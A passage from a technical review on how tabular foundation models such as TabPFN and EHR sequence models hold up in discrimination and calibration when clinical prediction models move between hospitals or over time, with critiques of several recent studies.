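Prediction is harder for patients outside the range of the context rows. When Zhang and colleagues gave TabPFN 31 points on simple curves, its predictions beyond the last point stayed near the last observed level, with wider uncertainty. Suppose creatinine at hospital A never exceeds 4 mg/dL, where the risk is 50%, and the odds of the outcome double with each extra 1 mg/dL. For a patient at B with a creatinine of 7, a logistic regression would continue the trend and predict odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. If TabPFN treats risks as it treated those curves, it would stay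 near 50%, as boosted trees would. Either could be right, and there is no way to tell which from A's data. A clinician also wouldn't see the extra uncertainty, because a prediction for a yes/no outcome is a single probability with no interval.

Nguyen and colleagues studied patients who are even further from the context. They show that in the limit where a new patient resembles no context patient more than any other, the network gives every such patient the same prediction, so it can't rank them. An equally weighted average of the context outcomes gives a rough idea of that prediction. With A's patients as context, the average is 20%, four times the event rate at B. The proof covers a network with one attention layer and an extreme shift. Real models have many layers and real shifts are smaller, so Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as the end point of a trend.

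Accuracy changed in opposite directions in two of Nguyen and colleagues' datasets. In one, TabPFN predicted the type of forest from context rows at 2,000 to 2,500 metres, and its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 6.9% above 3,000 metres, where other species grow. In the other, the context rows were men in the 1994 US census and the query rows were women. Accuracy in predicting whether a person had a high income rose from 82.0% to 91.4%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this was because "low income" was the right guess more often for women.

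#### Columns that hospital B doesn't record

Patients at B can also differ from the context because a column is missing. TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5 add a marker to every missing cell, so the network can use the fact that a value is missing. This is useful at A but risky at B. In the earlier lactate example, patients at A without the test had a 10% risk. If B doesn't record lactate at all and the team leaves the column empty, every patient at B looks like a patient at A whose clinician saw no reason to order the test. A model that used only lactate would predict a 10% risk for everyone.

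With a tabular foundation model, unlike a task-specific one, the team can delete the lactate column from the context rows and predict again without refitting. In the example, every patient's prediction would become 20%, the average risk at A. That is still too high for B, but it no longer depends on who ordered tests at A. The team should then repeat the validation, because removing the column in effect creates a new model. If lactate was an important predictor, the new model will also rank patients less well.

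### Drift-Resilient TabPFN

If pretraining on identical generators is the weakness, developers can let the generator change, as *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) does for changes over time. Each synthetic table covers several periods. A second random graph uses the period to change a few links in the first graph, so some relationships between variables drift while most stay the same. Depending on which links change, the table can show covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or a mixture. The network receives the period of every row and learns to extrapolate trends by predicting later periods from earlier ones.

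Helli and colleagues tested the model on eight synthetic and ten real datasets, with the later periods held out. The comparison models were the standard TabPFN, three kinds of boosted trees and neural networks from a benchmark on changes over time. The table shows the best result among them for each measure:

| Measure | Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, later periods: AUROC | 0.844 | 0.749 |
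| Synthetic data, later periods: ECE | 12.6 points | 16.4 points |
| Real data, later periods: AUROC | 0.822 | 0.820 |
| Real data, later periods: ECE | 6.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Real data, training periods: AUROC | 0.887 | 0.894 |

The large gain in AUROC was on synthetic data, where the shifts were stronger on average. On real data, calibration improved, but any difference in AUROC was within chance. The models in each row were tested on the same patients, so the usual objections to comparing expected calibration error (ECE) across hospitals matter less here. Among the other models, the standard TabPFN had the highest AUROC on the real data, and the best boosted trees reached 0.796, so most of the advantage over trees came from TabPFN itself and not from the changing prior.

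Nguyen and colleagues tried Drift-Resilient TabPFN on the 14 datasets they used to test their detector, CALD. They report that it lowered accuracy on the shifted data by 1.4 percentage points on average, and by 2.2 points on the seven datasets with harmful shifts. All seven shifts remained harmful.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Only one of the 14 shifts is a change over time, in a bank's marketing calls before and after September 2008. The others are changes of place, population or type of image or text, which the drifting prior doesn't model. Performance became measurably worse on three datasets, all of them images converted to 512 or 768 columns. Helli and colleagues built their model on the first TabPFN, which handled about 100 columns, so some of the loss may come from the older network.

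For a move from hospital A to hospital B, though, the negative result is more relevant. Drift-Resilient TabPFN needs context rows from several dated periods to work out a trend, so it might suit hospital A if A keeps using a model for years. But rows from A contain no trend that would predict how patients at B differ. Helli and colleagues list shifts between places as future work.

### Tests on public benchmarks

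TableShift is a public benchmark of 15 yes/no prediction tasks, each with a built-in shift between the training data and a second test set. Its developers compared 19 kinds of model, which didn't include current foundation models. According to Helli and colleagues' summary, methods designed for distribution shift didn't consistently beat boosted trees, and they usually did worse on unshifted data.

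*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models with default settings on three of the tasks: four versions of TabPFN, two of TabICL, and Mitra, LimiX and TabFM.

| Task | Shift | Training rows | Shifted test rows | Loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated blood lead in children | Household poverty level | 11,807 | 11,466 | Largest |
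| Repayment of a home equity credit line | Frequency of the outcome | 2,220 | 6,914 | Moderate |
| Voter turnout | Other US regions to the South | 37,548 | 23,103 | Smallest |

The AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under shift, and models that did better on unshifted data also tended to do better on shifted data. Loza and colleagues conclude that tabular foundation models have no inherent robustness to shift. Their data show that the models lose accuracy, but they included no logistic regression or boosted trees for comparison, so we can't tell whether a loss of 0.060 is more or less than a task-specific model would show on the same children.

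They also measured only AUROC, so they would have missed any harm to calibration. Pure label shift leaves AUROC unchanged, and its drop on the credit task means that something besides the outcome's frequency also differed. Loza and colleagues call label shift the most relevant type for these models, although their largest losses came from the poverty shift.

Loza and colleagues' comparison of pretraining data is flawed because most or all of the models they classed as pretrained on real tables were pretrained on synthetic ones. This group, made up of the four TabPFN versions and TabFM, had the highest AUROC on shifted data but no smaller losses. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes both TabPFN-2.5 and its predecessor as trained purely on synthetic data. A separate variant of TabPFN-2.5 received further training on 43 real tables, and Loza and colleagues don't specify which one they ran.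 Prior Labs also pretrained TabPFN-3 only on synthetic tables, and Loza and colleagues themselves write that TabFM learned from hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets. The study therefore can't show whether pretraining on real tables helps. The earlier TabDPT, which was pretrained on real data, was not among the nine.

#### Comparisons with tuned task-specific models

*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark that includes the missing baselines. It compares three tabular foundation models with eight conventional ones, including logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks, on 142 datasets. Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues tuned the conventional models and combined the best versions, but used the foundation models unchanged. Some datasets are split randomly, some by date, and some by group, such as customer, country or hospital, so that no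 group appears in both the training and test data.

Foundation models did best on small datasets with random splits. On half of all datasets, a foundation model clearly beat every other model, and on another fifth it tied with the best conventional one. Foundation models trailed the tuned conventional models on grouped splits and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. They also seemed to trail on splits by date, but 57% of those datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. When Purucker and colleagues accounted for size, the gap on date splits was no longer significant, but the gap on grouped splits remained.

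A new hospital is a new group, so this result is the most direct general evidence against assuming that a foundation model will transfer better. Several members of the team built TabPFN or TabICLv2 or work at Prior Labs, so they had no obvious reason to want it. However, the grouped datasets vary, and only some involve a new place.

Purucker and colleagues also compared model rankings on grouped data under a random split and a split by group. In two example datasets, the rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between the two rankings were only 0.49 and 0.60, and between a fifth and a quarter of all model pairs changed places. Loza and colleagues found that models that did better on unshifted data usually did better on shifted data too, but on these two datasets, following that pattern would often have meant choosing the worse model.

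TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed the gap. Prior Labs reports that it ranks first overall on this benchmark, but that tuned neural networks still lead on grouped, date-based and large datasets. It matches the best conventional models on grouped splits of datasets with up to 100,000 rows. The changed prior may partly explain the improvement, but Prior Labs also enlarged the network and changed other parts of the model.

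Prior Labs also kept the column that identifies the group when evaluating its own models, although the standard procedure removes it when each row has its own outcome, as each patient does. Purucker and colleagues had already found that TabPFN-2.6 did much better on grouped data without their preprocessing, so their benchmark understated its performance. One plausible explanation is that the column lets the network separate patterns that vary between groups from those that don't. If a model's context rows come from several hospitals, the team could test it with and without the hospital column. If all the rows come from hospital A, the column can't help because its value is the same in every row.

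## Clinical comparisons of tabular foundation models with task-specific models

A tabular foundation model can outperform a task-specific model at hospital B without being more resistant to distribution shift. Suppose a foundation model's AUROC falls from 0.88 at hospital A to 0.80 at hospital B, while a logistic regression's falls from 0.80 to 0.78. The foundation model ranks B's patients better, but its AUROC fell by 0.08 and the regression's by 0.02, so its result at A was a much worse guide to its result at B. A team that has tested both models on its own patients can compare those scores directly, but a team that has only A's results needs to know how much each kind of model's performance usually drops at a new hospital. Few clinical studies report results from both the original and the new hospital for a foundation model and the task-specific models compared with it.

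### Performance without a shift

Even without a distribution shift between development and testing, a tabular foundation model usually has only a small advantage over a well-tuned task-specific model, and often has none. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve established methods on twelve yes/no prediction tasks, most of them about cancer. The datasets had 788 to 139,528 patients, and the outcome affected between 2.5% and 72% of them. TabPFN-2.5 had a higher AUROC than the best established method in two tasks and a lower one in ten, and most of the differences were no larger than 0.02. Boosted trees were the best established method in eleven tasks.

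This comparison puts TabPFN at a disadvantage because Shaktah and colleagues picked the best of its twelve rivals for each task by AUROC on the test patients. If all thirteen methods were equally good, TabPFN would come first by chance in about one of the twelve tasks. Its two wins are what one would expect if it is about as good as the other strong methods. Shaktah and colleagues also list 21 earlier clinical comparisons. Seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured established methods, and in seven the better method depended on the task.

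The ranking can also differ between hospitals when every model learns from local patients. *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2026) tested TabPFN-2.6, TabICL, XGBoost (a kind of boosted trees) and three other methods on seven tasks. The foundation models had the best average rank on emergency visits to one Boston hospital, but XGBoost led on intensive care stays from the eICU database. The "robustness" in the title refers to rare outcomes. The study trained and tested models separately within each database, so it doesn't test how well a model transfers from one to the other.

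The amount of data explains some of these differences. Pham, Nguyen Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, varied the number of training patients from 1,000 to 50,000. Foundation models did best with about 1,000 patients, and neural networks trained on the task overtook them beyond about 10,000. Foundation models also lost more accuracy than the best task-specific models as the number of columns grew from 10 to 500. They are therefore most promising for a small hospital with few patient records, whether or not its patients resemble those at other hospitals.

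### What the AWARE benchmark's cross-cohort tests measure

Pham and colleagues' benchmark lists "cross-cohort generalization" among its stress tests, but no result in the main text comes from a model trained on one hospital's patients and tested on another's, the test that hospital B needs. The team split each large dataset by patient, trained on one part and tested on the other. HIPE comes from a separate hospital system, and the paper calls it an external evaluation cohort, but the models reported for HIPE had learned from other HIPE patients. The eICU data cover more than 200 hospitals, but a split by patient puts the same hospitals on both sides. The cross-cohort results show that a method works when a team sets it up afresh in a new place, but they don't show whether a finished model would work if moved there.

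The benchmark also introduces a method called AWARE. A foundation model often can't process all of a large hospital's patient records, so researchers commonly give it only the labelled patients most similar to the new one. With hundreds of sparse columns, ordinary distance measures give poor matches. AWARE trains a small network that gives more weight to informative columns and places patients with the same outcome close together, then gives the foundation model the 1,024 nearest patients as context. Its advantage over ordinary matching grew as the outcome became rarer. It improved the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises the trade-off between positive predictive value and sensitivity, by 1.6% with five unaffected patients for each affected one and by about 12% with 500.

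One task on HIPE was to predict infection with a rare antibiotic-resistant bacterium. TabPFN had an AUROC of 0.719, XGBoost 0.755 and the best AWARE model 0.782, but the standard deviations between runs were 0.02 to 0.05, so the order is uncertain. The differences in PR-AUC were clearer, with 0.022 for TabPFN, 0.036 for XGBoost and 0.232 for the best AWARE model.

AWARE trains its matching network separately for every dataset and task, so it is partly a task-specific model, although Pham and colleagues describe it as needing no task-specific retraining. If hospital B used a version trained at hospital A, the network would choose similar patients by the columns that mattered at A. Those may be the wrong columns for B if, for example, clinicians at A order a test only for patients they are worried about and B orders it for everyone. The benchmark doesn't test this or assess calibration.

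### Calibration when the true risks are known

Hospitals record whether a patient had the outcome but not the patient's true risk, so calibration estimates from real patients are noisy. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, avoided this problem by simulating patients whose true risks were known. Ebrahim preregistered the analysis, including the rules for calling one model better than another.

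The simulation compared TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2 with a penalised logistic regression (FLIC). The penalty keeps the coefficients from becoming extreme when few patients have the outcome, and a correction makes the average predicted risk equal the observed event rate. The 48 main scenarios combined four kinds of relationship between eight inputs and the risk, three event rates (3%, 10% and 30%) and four development dataset sizes (200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients). The new patients always came from the same population as the development patients, so there was no distribution shift.

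The main measure was the average gap between a predicted risk and the true risk of patients with that prediction. Ebrahim called two models equivalent if the difference between their gaps was clearly below 1 percentage point, or 0.3 points at the 3% event rate:

| Calibration error compared with FLIC, 48 scenarios | TabPFN-3.5 | TabICLv2 | Mitra-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Equivalent | 44 | 40 | 44 |
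| Worse | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 0 | 2 |

"Equivalent" is a weak result here, because in 12 of the 48 scenarios even a model that returned the true risks counted only as equivalent to FLIC. The foundation models were better only with 200 patients and a 3% event rate (about six patients with the outcome), where FLIC's predictions were far too extreme. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, FLIC's typical calibration slope was between 0.72 and 0.75, while TabICLv2's was about 0.84 and the other two models' were closer to 1.

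A fixed set of scenarios can miss the conditions under which models differ, so Ebrahim also drew 1,000 designs at random, with 150 to 4,000 patients, 4 to 30 inputs and event rates of 2% to 40%. The foundation models looked better in these designs than in the main scenarios. Depending on the model, they beat FLIC by more than 1 percentage point in 25% to 38% of designs and never did worse by that much. Most of the designs where they won by that margin had few patients and many inputs. Apart from a few variants, the main scenarios all had eight inputs, which probably hid some of this advantage. Ebrahim's plan treats the random designs as the more general result, though a statistical model fitted to them also predicts small losses for the foundation models at 3,000 patients.

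Large samples did not guarantee good calibration for any model. Ebrahim called a fitted model weakly calibrated if its average risk was within 1 percentage point of the truth (0.3 points at the 3% event rate), its calibration intercept within 0.1 of 0 and its slope within 0.1 of 1. The table shows how many development samples of 3,000 patients produced such a model:

| Event rate | FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
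|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35% to 50% | 1% to 3% |
| 10% | 63% to 78% | 8% to 13% |
| 30% | 75% to 83% | 29% to 39% |

A model can be miscalibrated for hospital A's patients before hospital B uses it, and the team at B could mistake that error for distribution shift.

TabICLv2's poor result comes largely from one default setting. The software divides the model's log-odds by a "temperature" of 0.9, which makes predictions more extreme. A correct risk of 3%, for example, becomes about 2.1%. With 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, TabICLv2's average predicted risk was about 0.6 percentage points too low. When Ebrahim set the temperature to 1 at the 10% event rate, 62% to 71% of the samples gave a weakly calibrated model, instead of 8% to 13%. A hospital should record this setting with the model's version, because changing it changes the predicted risks.

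Ebrahim also checked whether the usual calibration tests work on foundation models. When outcomes were simulated from each model's own predictions, so that the model was perfectly calibrated, eleven tests wrongly reported miscalibration in 4.5% to 5.9% of cases, close to the intended 5%. The Cox test, the GiViTI belt and EDGE (a grouped test that Ebrahim helped to develop) detected real miscalibration more often than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test did. Hospital B can therefore use the same tests for either kind of model.

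### Calibration when the event rate changes

The simulation can't show what happens at a new hospital, so Ebrahim added an exploratory analysis of four public clinical datasets. Ebrahim trained each model on 100 random samples from one group of patients at each of four sizes, then tested it on a different group. In two of the five prediction tasks the event rate changed sharply:

| | Stroke trial | Sepsis records |
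|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Death or dependency at six months | Death in hospital |
| Development patients | United Kingdom | Admissions that did not meet the Sepsis-3 definition |
| New patients | All other countries | Admissions that met it |
| Event rate | 80%, then 55% | 4.9%, then 19% |
| Change in the log-odds of the event rate | −1.19 | +1.52 |
| Calibration-in-the-large, all models | −1.1 to −1.5 | +1.2 to +1.5 |
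| Average calibration error of FLIC and the foundation models | 20 to 22 points | 12 to 14 points |
| The same after recalibration on 500 local patients | 1.4 to 2.3 points | 2.5 to 3.3 points |

Calibration-in-the-large was wrong by about as much as the event rate had changed, so the models' inputs explained almost none of the change. In the stroke data, the true odds were between a third and a fifth of the predicted odds. The sepsis models used only age, sex and the number of septic episodes, none of which shows how severe the present infection is. Every kind of model failed in the same way, whatever the size of the development set. For the foundation models, this follows from the last section's account of the network.

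The foundation models were no more robust to this shift than logistic regression. In these two tasks, TabPFN-3.5's calibration error was 0.2 to 0.6 points larger than FLIC's at every development size, and TabICLv2's was 0.9 to 2.4 points larger. Mitra-v2's was sometimes slightly smaller and sometimes slightly larger. These differences are small compared with the errors themselves, which were 12 to 22 points. When the event rate stayed about the same, the results followed the same pattern as in the simulation. For death within 14 days of a stroke, TabPFN-3.5's error was 2.4 points smaller than FLIC's with 200 development patients, but only 0.05 points smaller with 3,000.

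One of the datasets, from the CRASH-2 trauma trial, allows a direct test of moving models to new hospitals. Ebrahim held out 74 of the trial's 270 hospitals and trained on patients from the rest. Even with 3,000 development patients, every model had a typical calibration slope of only 0.70 to 0.85, so the predicted risks were too extreme at the new hospitals.

Whether 100 local patients are enough to recalibrate a model depends on how poorly calibrated it is. After the two large shifts, recalibrating on 100 patients removed some of the calibration error, but recalibrating on 500 removed more. In the simulation, where the error was already small, recalibrating on 100 patients increased it, in one scenario from 1.5 to 3.5 points for TabPFN-3.5. When the model was developed on 3,000 patients from the same population, recalibrating on 500 patients also increased the error, by 0.4 to 1.1 points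 for FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2. A team should therefore measure calibration before recalibrating any kind of model.

Recalibration also left some error, and EDGE still rejected good calibration in 37% to 100% of the real-data samples, depending on the outcome. That may partly reflect the size of the test groups, since large groups reveal small errors. The real-data results are less certain than the simulation results because Ebrahim changed parts of the registered plan for them. For example, the CRASH-2 file has no dates, so Ebrahim held out hospitals instead of splitting the patients by time as planned. The published analysis also focuses on calibration, so it doesn't show whether foundation models keep their ranking of patients better than logistic regression does.

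### Nineteen years of a Brazilian renal registry

In *Beyond Single-Objective Accuracy*, Campos, Rocha and colleagues measured how models performed through real changes in record-keeping. Their registry covers 67,267 patients and about 9.6 million records from 1997 to 2015. Each row counts 500 kinds of event, such as dialysis sessions and drugs dispensed, for one patient in one year, and the models predict whether the patient dies in that calendar year. For every test year from 2007 to 2015, they trained boosted trees and random forests on the preceding years and gave the same years to TabPFN and TabICL as context rows. No patient appeared in both the training and test data. The study therefore covers models that are updated every year and does not test moving a finished model to another hospital.

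Two years stood out. In 2012, a change in billing rules altered how often the registry recorded certain drugs, while mortality stayed fairly stable. In 2015, an administrative cut-off shortened the period that the records covered, so patients had fewer recorded events and recorded mortality fell from about 10% to 4.2%. The table gives the PR-AUC, averaged over several choices of training years:

| Model | Stable years | 2012 | 2015 | Drop from stable years to 2015 |
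|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.138 | 0.060 (30%) |
| TabPFN | 0.196 | 0.209 | 0.131 | 0.065 (33%) |
| TabICL | 0.209 | 0.206 | 0.129 | 0.080 (38%) |
| LightGBM | 0.179 | 0.184 | 0.101 | 0.078 (44%) |
| Random forest | 0.159 | 0.169 | 0.084 | 0.075 (47%) |

TabICL performed best in the stable years and XGBoost in 2015, and Campos and colleagues conclude that the best model depends on the kind of shift. Their description of gradient boosting as more resilient in 2015 holds for XGBoost but not for LightGBM, another gradient boosting model, which had a larger relative drop than either foundation model. The gaps between XGBoost, TabPFN and TabICL in 2015 are only 0.007 to 0.009. The 2012 change barely affected this measure, although Campos and colleagues report a decline in that year.

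The lower event rate may also explain much of the fall in PR-AUC in 2015. A model that ranks patients at random has a PR-AUC about equal to the event rate, so its PR-AUC would have dropped by 58%, from about 0.10 to 0.042. All five models fell by a smaller percentage, so the drop doesn't show that they ranked patients worse in 2015. Comparisons between models within the same year remain fair.

#### Why the ranking changed

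Campos and colleagues trace the problem in 2015 partly to drug records. TabICL relied heavily on records of iron and sevelamer (a drug that lowers phosphate), which depend on reimbursement and documentation rules as well as on illness. To test this explanation, they set all eleven drug columns to zero for the 2015 patients. F1, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity, rose for all five models in the table above, including TabPFN (from 0.141 to 0.201), XGBoost (from 0.149 to 0.181) and TabICL (from 0.166 to 0.186). The misleading columns therefore lowered F1 for both kinds of model, and removing their values changed how the models ranked. Campos and colleagues could also have deleted the columns from the foundation models' context rows, but they didn't try that.

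The table's yearly counts may also have contributed to the problem. If they come from the same year as the death, as the description suggests, a patient who dies in March has only three months of dialysis sessions, so models could learn to associate low counts with death. In 2015 everybody's counts were low because the records stopped early, and this association would have misled every model.

The 2015 ranking also changes within the paper. Campos and colleagues report F1 for that year in two places, both for models trained on the preceding ten years. In the overall comparison, XGBoost scored 0.164 and TabICL 0.109. In the drug experiment, before they changed any columns, XGBoost scored 0.149 and TabICL 0.166. They don't explain this discrepancy, which is larger than most of the gaps behind the claimed reversal. When they instead trained the models each year on all earlier data, XGBoost and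 TabPFN had the same average PR-AUC, 0.202, and TabICL had 0.195. The models perform about equally in most of these variations.

Drift-Resilient TabPFN, the version pretrained on tables that change over time, had the highest average PR-AUC in its comparison, at 0.249. The next best model had 0.173. In 2015 its F1, averaged over patients who died and those who survived, fell by about 3%, while that of the standard foundation models fell by more than 10%. But this model is missing from the comparison of stable years, 2012 and 2015, so its drop in PR-AUC can't be compared with the others.

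#### Limits of the comparison

Campos and colleagues gave the foundation models at most about 3,000 patient-years with a death and 3,000 without for each training window, while the tree models used every row of a balanced training set. They also chose the 500 columns by their usefulness to LightGBM, a tree model. Both choices favour the trees, so XGBoost's small lead in 2015 is weak evidence that trees cope better with a change in records.

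The balanced training data cause a larger problem for calibration. Half of the training rows were deaths, compared with about 10% of the test rows in a typical year and 4.2% in 2015. A model that learned the balanced data perfectly would predict odds about 9 times too high in a typical year and 23 times too high in 2015. The team created this label shift, and it affects every model. The reported expected calibration errors, from 9 percentage points for the random forest to 26 for TabICL, are therefore weak evidence of which model's predicted risks would stay accurate after a real change. Correcting the odds for the known 50% rate in the training data would have removed this part of the error.

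### TabPFN at outside hospitals

Several recent studies tested TabPFN on patients from a hospital that had supplied none of its context rows. The table sets three of them side by side, including the in-hospital study of NIVPredict from an earlier section:

| Prediction | Model | AUROC at development | AUROC outside | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough variant asthma | TabPFN | 0.964 | 0.858 | −0.106 |
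| | XGBoost | 0.890 | 0.912 | +0.022 |
| Acute kidney injury | TabPFN | 0.953 | 0.859 | −0.094 |
| | LightGBM, the best rival | 0.935 | not reported | – |
| Failure of non-invasive ventilation | NIVPredict (TabPFN) | 0.793 | 0.772 | −0.021 |
| | Updated HACOR score | 0.717 | 0.709 | −0.008 |

#### Cough variant asthma

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model*, used 54 routine blood measurements to identify patients whose chronic cough came from asthma. TabPFN's context rows were 428 patients from one hospital in Wuhan. Its AUROC was 0.074 higher than XGBoost's on 105 other patients from the same years and 0.079 higher on 59 later patients at the same hospital, but 0.054 lower on 78 patients at a second hospital in Wuhan.

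The 95% intervals for the outside scores are 0.763 to 0.943 for TabPFN and 0.842 to 0.982 for XGBoost, so either model could be better there. The gap between the models went from 0.074 in TabPFN's favour to 0.054 in XGBoost's, a change of 1.9 to 2.5 standard errors, depending on how closely the two models' errors are correlated. That change is harder to attribute to chance, and it is some evidence that TabPFN lost more performance than XGBoost in the move, though it comes from one small study.

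One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues filled in missing values for XGBoost but left them missing for TabPFN. TabPFN could therefore learn from which tests staff had ordered, and relying on that information can mislead it at another hospital. Yang and colleagues didn't run TabPFN on filled-in data, so this explanation is untested.

At a cut-off of 50%, TabPFN had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 86% at the outside hospital, while XGBoost had 91% and 63%. Yang and colleagues describe TabPFN's performance as more balanced, but they had recalibrated only TabPFN, using the training patients, so the same cut-off wasn't equivalent for the two models. For screening, a model that misses 29% of cases may be worse than one that misses 9% but raises more false alarms.

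#### Acute kidney injury

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, predicted kidney injury during a hospital stay from data recorded in the 24 hours before admission. They used data from 44,324 patients at a Chinese hospital and gave TabPFN 10,000 of them as context. On held-out patients, TabPFN had the highest AUROC of eight models, at 0.953, compared with 0.935 for LightGBM and 0.805 for logistic regression. TabPFN's AUROC fell to 0.859 in the American MIMIC-IV database. The article doesn't report the other models' AUROCs on MIMIC-IV, so readers can't tell whether TabPFN still did better than LightGBM there.

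Even TabPFN's own drop of 0.094 is hard to interpret. Some of the original inputs don't exist in MIMIC-IV, so Xu and colleagues rebuilt the model on the inputs that the two sources share. The 0.953 comes from the full model, so part of the drop may be due to the lost inputs rather than the new patients. The main external test also excluded everyone with more than four missing inputs, which left only 3,850 of the 40,960 eligible patients. Of the three filters the team tried, this one gave the highest AUROC, although the differences were small. A hospital that wants to score all its patients would need the result without the filter.

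Kidney injury was also more common in the American patients, affecting between 27.2% and 51.2% of them, depending on the filter, compared with 11.7% of the Chinese patients. The odds were therefore about three to eight times higher. Xu and colleagues describe the calibration as reasonable in both groups, which could be true only if the inputs accounted for nearly all of that increase. They recommend evaluating recalibration before any clinical use, and B's team will probably need to recalibrate after an increase that large.

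## Models pretrained on patient records

Electronic health record (EHR) foundation models, also called sequence models, learn from the records of real patients, unlike TabPFN and similar models, which learn from synthetic tables and so have no medical knowledge in their weights. An EHR foundation model takes a patient's history as a timed sequence of diagnoses, tests, drugs and procedures, and condenses it into several hundred numbers. A hospital then fits a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, to predict an outcome from those numbers.

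### How a sequence model learns

Several of the studies below use versions of CLMBR, a sequence model from Stanford. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, built theirs as follows:

1. Give every diagnosis, laboratory test, drug and procedure a code from a fixed vocabulary, and add the broader codes above it. H61.23, for impacted earwax in both ears, also counts as H61.2 and H61.
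2. Arrange each patient's codes by day, with the patient's age and the time since the previous entry.
3. Train a network to predict the next day's codes from the days before. This needs no outcome labels, because the record itself supplies the answer.
4. Freeze the network and use it to compute a summary of 800 numbers for each labelled patient.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the summary.

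Pretraining could help under distribution shift because the network learns from far more patients than the classifier does. Suppose hospital A has 2,000 labelled patients, and only three of them take a new diabetes drug. A logistic regression on counts of codes can't learn a useful weight for the drug, so it would ignore the drug at hospital B, where it is common. A network pretrained on a million patients has processed the drug alongside diabetes codes many times. It can give patients on the drug summaries similar to those of other people with diabetes, so the classifier can use what it learned from those other patients.

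Pretraining could also make predictions worse at a new hospital. The network skips any code that isn't in its vocabulary, which comes from the pretraining hospital. The network also learns that hospital's habits, so a lactate order can push a patient's summary towards those of very sick patients even where the test is routine. Pretraining cannot correct for a different event rate, because the classifier learns the average risk from its own labelled patients.

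### Later years at the same hospital

The 2023 study tested whether pretraining protects a model against change over time. Guo and colleagues pretrained the network and fitted the classifiers on Stanford records from 2009 to 2012. They tested the resulting models on other patients from those years, on patients from 2013 to 2016, and on patients from 2017 to 2021. They compared these models with a logistic regression on the codes each patient had in four time windows before the prediction.

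After five to nine years, the AUROC had decayed by 3% on average for the sequence model and 7% for the logistic regression. Those averages describe tasks in which discrimination clearly fell. Readmission went the other way:

| Loss of AUROC | Sequence model | Logistic regression on counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stay of seven days or more, average | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Transfer to intensive care, 2017–2021 | 3.3% | 8.0% |
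| Readmission within 30 days, 2017–2021 | 7.3% | 4.4% |

The sequence model ranked patients better than the logistic regression in every period for three of the four outcomes, again with readmission as the exception. Its calibration was sometimes better than the regression's and sometimes worse. For long stays and deaths in 2017–2021, a network of the same design trained directly on each outcome was better calibrated than the pretrained one.

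Guo and colleagues also varied the number of pretraining patients from 36,000 to 1.8 million, and found that discrimination in 2020 and 2021 improved as that number grew. But the largest set included data up to 2019 and the smallest only up to 2012, so some of the gain may come from more recent data. All the patients were from Stanford, so the codes and coding habits were largely those the network had learned in pretraining.

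### A shared model at other hospitals

Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, tested a later version of CLMBR at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and on adult patients from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data. Stanford had pretrained the model on the records of 2.57 million patients and released the weights. The eight outcomes were death, long stays, readmission and five abnormal laboratory results.

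The team used the shared network in two ways. It either kept the network frozen and fitted only the classifier on local outcomes, or first continued the pretraining on local records. The comparison models were boosted trees on counts and a sequence model pretrained from scratch, both built locally:

| Mean AUROC over eight outcomes | SickKids | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
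| Stanford network, frozen | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford network, pretraining continued locally | 0.901 | 0.848 |
| Sequence model pretrained locally from scratch | 0.900 | 0.850 |

The frozen network's lead over the boosted trees could be due to chance at both hospitals. About two thirds of its lead at SickKids came from one outcome, very low blood sodium, which affected only 92 of 37,960 patients, perhaps 14 of them in the test set. The boosted trees were better at predicting long stays at both hospitals, even after the network's pretraining was continued. Continued pretraining did give a clear gain on average, and the resulting network matched one built locally from scratch.

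The sequence models also looked much better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 and 1.6 for the trees. But the trees seem to have been a weak baseline. Only 0.2% of patients at SickKids had low sodium, and the trees' ECE for that outcome was 1.3 points, so predicting zero risk for everyone would have given a lower ECE. Recalibrating the trees might have removed much of the gap.

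#### How much local data the shared model needed

With continued pretraining, a classifier fitted on 128 labelled patients performed about as well as boosted trees trained on all the labelled patients. Its mean AUROC was 0.850 at SickKids and 0.798 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.855 and 0.807 for the boosted trees. Boosted trees trained on the same 128 patients reached 0.752 and 0.710. Half of the 128 patients had the outcome when enough such patients were available.

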